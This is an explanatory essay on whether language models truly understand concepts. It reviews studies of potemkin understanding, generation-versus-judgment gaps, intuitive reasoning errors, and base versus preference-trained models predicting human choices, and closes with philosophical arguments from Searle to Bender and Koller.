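$$\frac{1-a}{1-c}$$

For the yes-or-no classification questions, $c$ is one half, so the formula doubles the share of wrong answers. For writing and editing, the researchers treated $c$ as zero. Suppose a model defines 30 concepts correctly and gets 216 of 300 classification questions about them right. It is wrong 28% of the time, so its failure rate for classification is $0.28/0.5 = 0.56$. If it writes acceptable examples of 18 of the 30 concepts, its failure rate for writing is 0.40.

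These invented figures are close to the real average failure rates, which were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both writing and editing. Models varied a good deal. When writing examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a failure rate of 0.23 and Qwen2-VL had one of 0.62. Requiring a model to give the definition and also classify several examples correctly made its later answers only modestly more reliable.

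A model could fail in this way because it consistently follows a slightly wrong rule, or because it has no stable rule. To distinguish the two, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, so it often had no stable rule. The reasoning model o3-mini contradicted itself less than 2% of the time.

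### Whether people fail in the same way

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, that the researchers tested no people, and that doubling the error rates makes them look worse. Doubling is a reasonable correction for guessing, but a reader could easily mistake the resulting 0.55 for the share of wrong answers, which was about 27%. The post wrongly halves the writing and editing figures as well. The researchers had doubled only the classification figures, so models did fail 40% of the time at writing and editing.

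The lack of a comparison with humans is the more serious problem, because the argument depends on people not failing in this way. The researchers support that assumption only with examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make.

Some people do make such mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people who could correctly explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistook 798 for an odd number. In the paper's own study, 142 people and 46 models completed short everyday stories. Both did well when a pot of soup was on a stove and someone turned the stove on. When the soup was on a table instead, both often said that turning on the stove would warm the soup. People chose the better completion 71% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2.

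A second group of people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so carelessness does not explain all the mistakes. People's knowledge, too, evidently depends on how a question presents it. This weakens the claim that potemkins are alien to human thinking, but it does not show how often a person who has just defined a haiku would fail to complete one. The tester can find out by giving people the same cases.

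### What newer models do

The models in the potemkin study are now old, and the evidence about newer ones comes from related tests. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether ten models, the newest being GPT-5.2, were consistent with their own use of 491 concepts. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then had to answer it. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example of something with certain attributes, then denied that the line had all of them. Consistency varied widely between models and tests.

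Consistency was a poor guide to reliability. Doctors had previously identified a set of mistakes that models make about medical cases. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' general medical knowledge. The comparison covered only ten models, and within a single model, consistency did not predict which concepts would lead to mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig also note that they could not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes, since a model that approves everything it writes would look very consistent.

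A model that understands a concept should answer questions about it consistently, but a model with a stable misconception will too. The tester therefore needs some cases whose answers she knows from another source.

Transfer is also still uneven. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested three models on problems in physical worlds other than our own. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of five trials, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini 3.1 Pro one, but fifteen trials are too few to rank them. The models tended to fail at different stages, which a single overall score would have hidden.

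### Making and judging

Most people can recognise a good story more easily than they can write one. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), West and colleagues proposed that the opposite is true of models. They claimed that a model understands less than a person who could produce equally good work, not that it understands nothing.

One test of understanding had models and people do a task and then choose the best answer to the same kind of task from a list. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 beat people at producing answers but did worse at choosing them. GPT-4 picked the right summary of an article every time when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

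Second, the researchers asked models questions about their own work. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one design. People answered such questions about the models' texts more accurately than the models did. The evidence from images is weaker because one system drew the pictures and different ones answered the questions, so a gap between them doesn't show that a system fails to understand what it produces.

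More recent studies find that models are sometimes better at judging answers than producing them, and sometimes the reverse. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning switched off, were better at judging whether an answer was acceptable than at listing all the acceptable answers. On one type of task, letting them reason closed most of the gap. *GENIUS* (2026) reports that image models often answered questions about a request correctly but then failed to draw what it asked for. *The Future of Facts* (2026) says that models are typically better at checking than generating, and suggests that the 2023 result may have a different cause.

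The old paradox does survive in mathematics. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) damaged the reasoning in correct solutions but kept the final answers. They removed a step, shuffled the steps, left out a fact the problem needed or replaced the argument with a circular one. Nine reasoning models then solved the original problems and graded the damaged solutions.

| | Solved the problem | Noticed the damaged reasoning |
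|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | at least 94.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | at least 94.7% | 51.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | at least 94.7% | 83.4% |
| 195 people, on easier problems | 80.8% | 74.5% |

One damaged solution justified its answer with an invented "Law of Categorical Consistency". GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited the student with an equation she had not written.

Some of the gap may reflect disagreement about what counts as a flaw. A grader can reasonably forgive a missing step that any reader could fill in, and people were close to chance on those cases too. But the instructions were to mark such solutions down, and Sun and colleagues found a plausible cause. Models often worked out the answer themselves and accepted the flawed reasoning when the solution's answer matched theirs. When the researchers altered the internal activity of four open models so that it represented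 a wrong final answer, many verdicts flipped. Rewarding only final answers does little to teach a model to check an argument.

In open-ended work, writing a good essay is poor evidence that a model can judge essays, and a model that judges well may still write badly. The tests of humour, research taste and physics in the worked cases mostly measured judging, so it remains unclear whether the models can produce good work in those areas.

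### Intuitive errors that disappeared

A colony of bats in a cave doubles in size every day and fills the cave after 60 days. After how many days was the cave half full? The answer is 59, though many people say 30. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gave 150 such puzzles to a series of OpenAI models. They also asked 50 questions with a false assumption built in, such as where whales have their gills. They wrote new versions of the well-known puzzles so that the models could not simply recall the answers.

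| | Puzzles: correct | Puzzles: intuitive error | False assumptions: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 18% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 59% | 15% | 74% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 96% | 0% | 88% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 26% |

Smaller and earlier models mostly gave answers that made no sense. The human-like error appeared as models improved, then largely vanished with ChatGPT.

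ChatGPT did about as well on the puzzles when it was forbidden to explain itself. GPT-4 still solved 88% of them, and the change for GPT-3.5 was small enough to be chance. So writing out its reasoning probably doesn't explain ChatGPT's results, even though telling GPT-3 to use algebra cut its intuitive errors from 80% to 29%. Many of GPT-3's new answers were wrong in other ways.

Another possible explanation is that the newer models had trained on similar puzzles. After seeing two solved examples of one type, GPT-3 went from 2% correct to 92%. That type needs no understanding, because the answer repeats a number in the question. Practice is a less convincing explanation for the puzzles with false assumptions, which have little in common with one another, although examples helped there too.

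Human feedback is a third possible explanation. Hagendorff and colleagues point out that OpenAI had already used it on the GPT-3 model that made the errors, so it can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI did improve the procedure for ChatGPT by having trainers write both sides of practice conversations. Model size is unlikely to explain GPT-3.5's performance, since it was probably about as large as its predecessor, but size may have helped GPT-4. OpenAI published too little about how it trained these models to determine the cause.

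A companion study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), suggests that GPT-3 was reacting to particular phrases. When the researchers removed the words "more than" from puzzles about two prices, the model answered all of them correctly. The change also made the puzzles easier, so this is only partial evidence.

A better test would be just as difficult, but the shortcut would fail. A model that has learned to subtract one from the total number of days will correctly say that the bats half-filled the cave after 59 days. If asked when the cave was a quarter full, it will again say 59 days, but the correct answer is 58. A tester can do something similar with jokes by finding out which feature the training examples shared and writing good jokes without it.

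### Pleasing people and predicting them

A comedian has to know what will make people laugh, which may differ from what people say they approve of. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested whether training on people's approval also helps models predict what people do.

The researchers compared 120 base models with versions of the same models that had been trained further, usually on both example answers and human preferences. The main test used 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds. In the bargaining game, for example, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value with every refusal. The researchers gave a model the rules and the history so far and recorded the probability it assigned to "accept". In each pair, they counted the model whose probabilities correlated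 better with people's choices as the better predictor.

| Decisions | Base model won | Trained model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion by a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-choice games | 81 | 13 |
| Two-choice games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won the repeated games 213 to 22, but trained models won when people played once or chose between lotteries. Even within the bargaining game, trained models won 61 to 32 on first-round decisions, while base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on.

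The researchers' explanation is that trained models predict how people ought to behave. In a single round, people and trained models both stay fairly close to the textbook solution, but over several rounds people bluff, bear grudges and punish bad offers. Raters seldom approve of this, so training makes spiteful answers rarer. A trained model may then predict that a player will accept a fair third offer that a real person would refuse out of anger at the first two.

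The trained models won in the one-round games, so they had not simply become worse overall. The researchers conclude that these models still have the relevant knowledge and that training changed which behaviour they express. But prompting models to predict what a human would do did not bring out that knowledge, and base models won 105 to 3 in the two games tested. Training may also have damaged a more specific ability, such as using a long history.

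The study has several limitations. Many pairs came from the same model families, so the 235 comparisons are not independent, although the pattern held across all 23 families. The models answered without reasoning first, which may have put trained models at a disadvantage. The players' opponents were language models, though the players didn't know this for certain. We also can't separate the effect of preference training from that of example answers.

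Still, it gives good reason not to assume that a model that pleases an audience can predict how that audience will react. A developer who wants to forecast people's reactions to a joke should test the base model as well as the trained one. She could also fine-tune a separate model on recorded reactions, much as Skobelev and colleagues did with survey answers.

### Whether passing the tests would be enough

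Some philosophers would deny that a model understands even if it passed every test above. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese texts and a rule book in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to assemble replies that a native speaker would think another native speaker wrote. Searle understands no Chinese, and he argues that a computer running the same program would not understand it either, because it too would only rearrange symbols.

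The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of the system and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply think this begs the question, since the memorised system might understand even if the man does not. Searle's argument assumes perfect performance, so evidence about how well models perform, including good test results and potemkins, can't count for or against it.

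Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between language and what a speaker wants to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people chatting over it. The octopus manages small talk, but when the other person is facing an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't give a useful answer.

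Today's chatbots can answer many such questions, but they have usually trained on many texts about bears and weapons, while the octopus had never encountered anything like the bear. Their success may still show that form teaches more than Bender and Koller thought. Most chatbots have also trained on more than form. Bender and Koller allowed that a program together with its tests could give a learner some access to meaning. Human comparisons plausibly do so too, because they record whether an answer gave someone what they wanted. To test the original claim, researchers would have to train a model on text alone and ask it about situations that the text neither describes nor implies.

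Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues argue in *Generating meaning* (2024) that understanding depends on action. In their view, animals learn what things are by acting on them and seeing what changes, with their own survival at stake, and words and concepts later build on that experience. A language model, by contrast, receives its data passively. The results of *The Grounding Gap* (2026) are consistent with this view. When 21 models listed properties of abstract concepts, they mentioned inner states less often than people do and gave more verbal associations, and larger models did no better. But this difference does not necessarily mean that the models fail to understand, and two of them had internal features that tracked the categories people use.

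Alan Turing took the opposite approach in 1950, proposing to replace the question of whether machines can think with a test of conversation. Ned Block objected in 1981 that a machine could in principle pass by looking up a stored reply to every possible conversation. No real machine could store that many replies, but the objection persuades some people that they should look inside a model as well as test its behavior. The experiment that flipped a model's verdict by altering a represented answer did this, and it showed what the verdict depended on. Studdiford and Lupyan similarly found that models' human-like answers depended more on neurons that respond to particular content than on those that respond to abstract structure. They take this as a sign that people rely on pattern matching too, though they could not look inside people in the same way.

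*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that current models have substantial functional understanding in limited areas, because they generalise systematically and reason in several steps. It argues that they still lack human, experiential understanding, because they have no body and do not learn continuously.

| View | Results that could change it | Results that could not |
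|---|---|---|
| Searle: running a program is never enough | None of the tests above | Any success or failure in conversation |
| Bender and Koller: form alone can't teach meaning | Reliable transfer by a model trained only on text, in situations the text doesn't cover | Success by a model that also had images, feedback or program tests |
| Pezzulo and colleagues: understanding grows out of action | A passively trained model that predicts the effects of new actions as well as one that has acted | Fluent descriptions of actions |
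| Behaviour is enough | Failures on new or reworded cases where people succeed | Arguments about what the machine is made of |
| Behaviour needs internal support | Evidence that the model relies on a shortcut, or on the relevant structure | A high score by itself |

Human feedback makes no difference to Searle's argument. It could matter to Bender and Koller's, because it carries information about what people want. It also matters somewhat to those who stress action, since in reinforcement learning a model's own attempts have consequences. But the only consequence is usually a score, which can indicate that a joke failed but doesn't let the model observe how the audience reacted.
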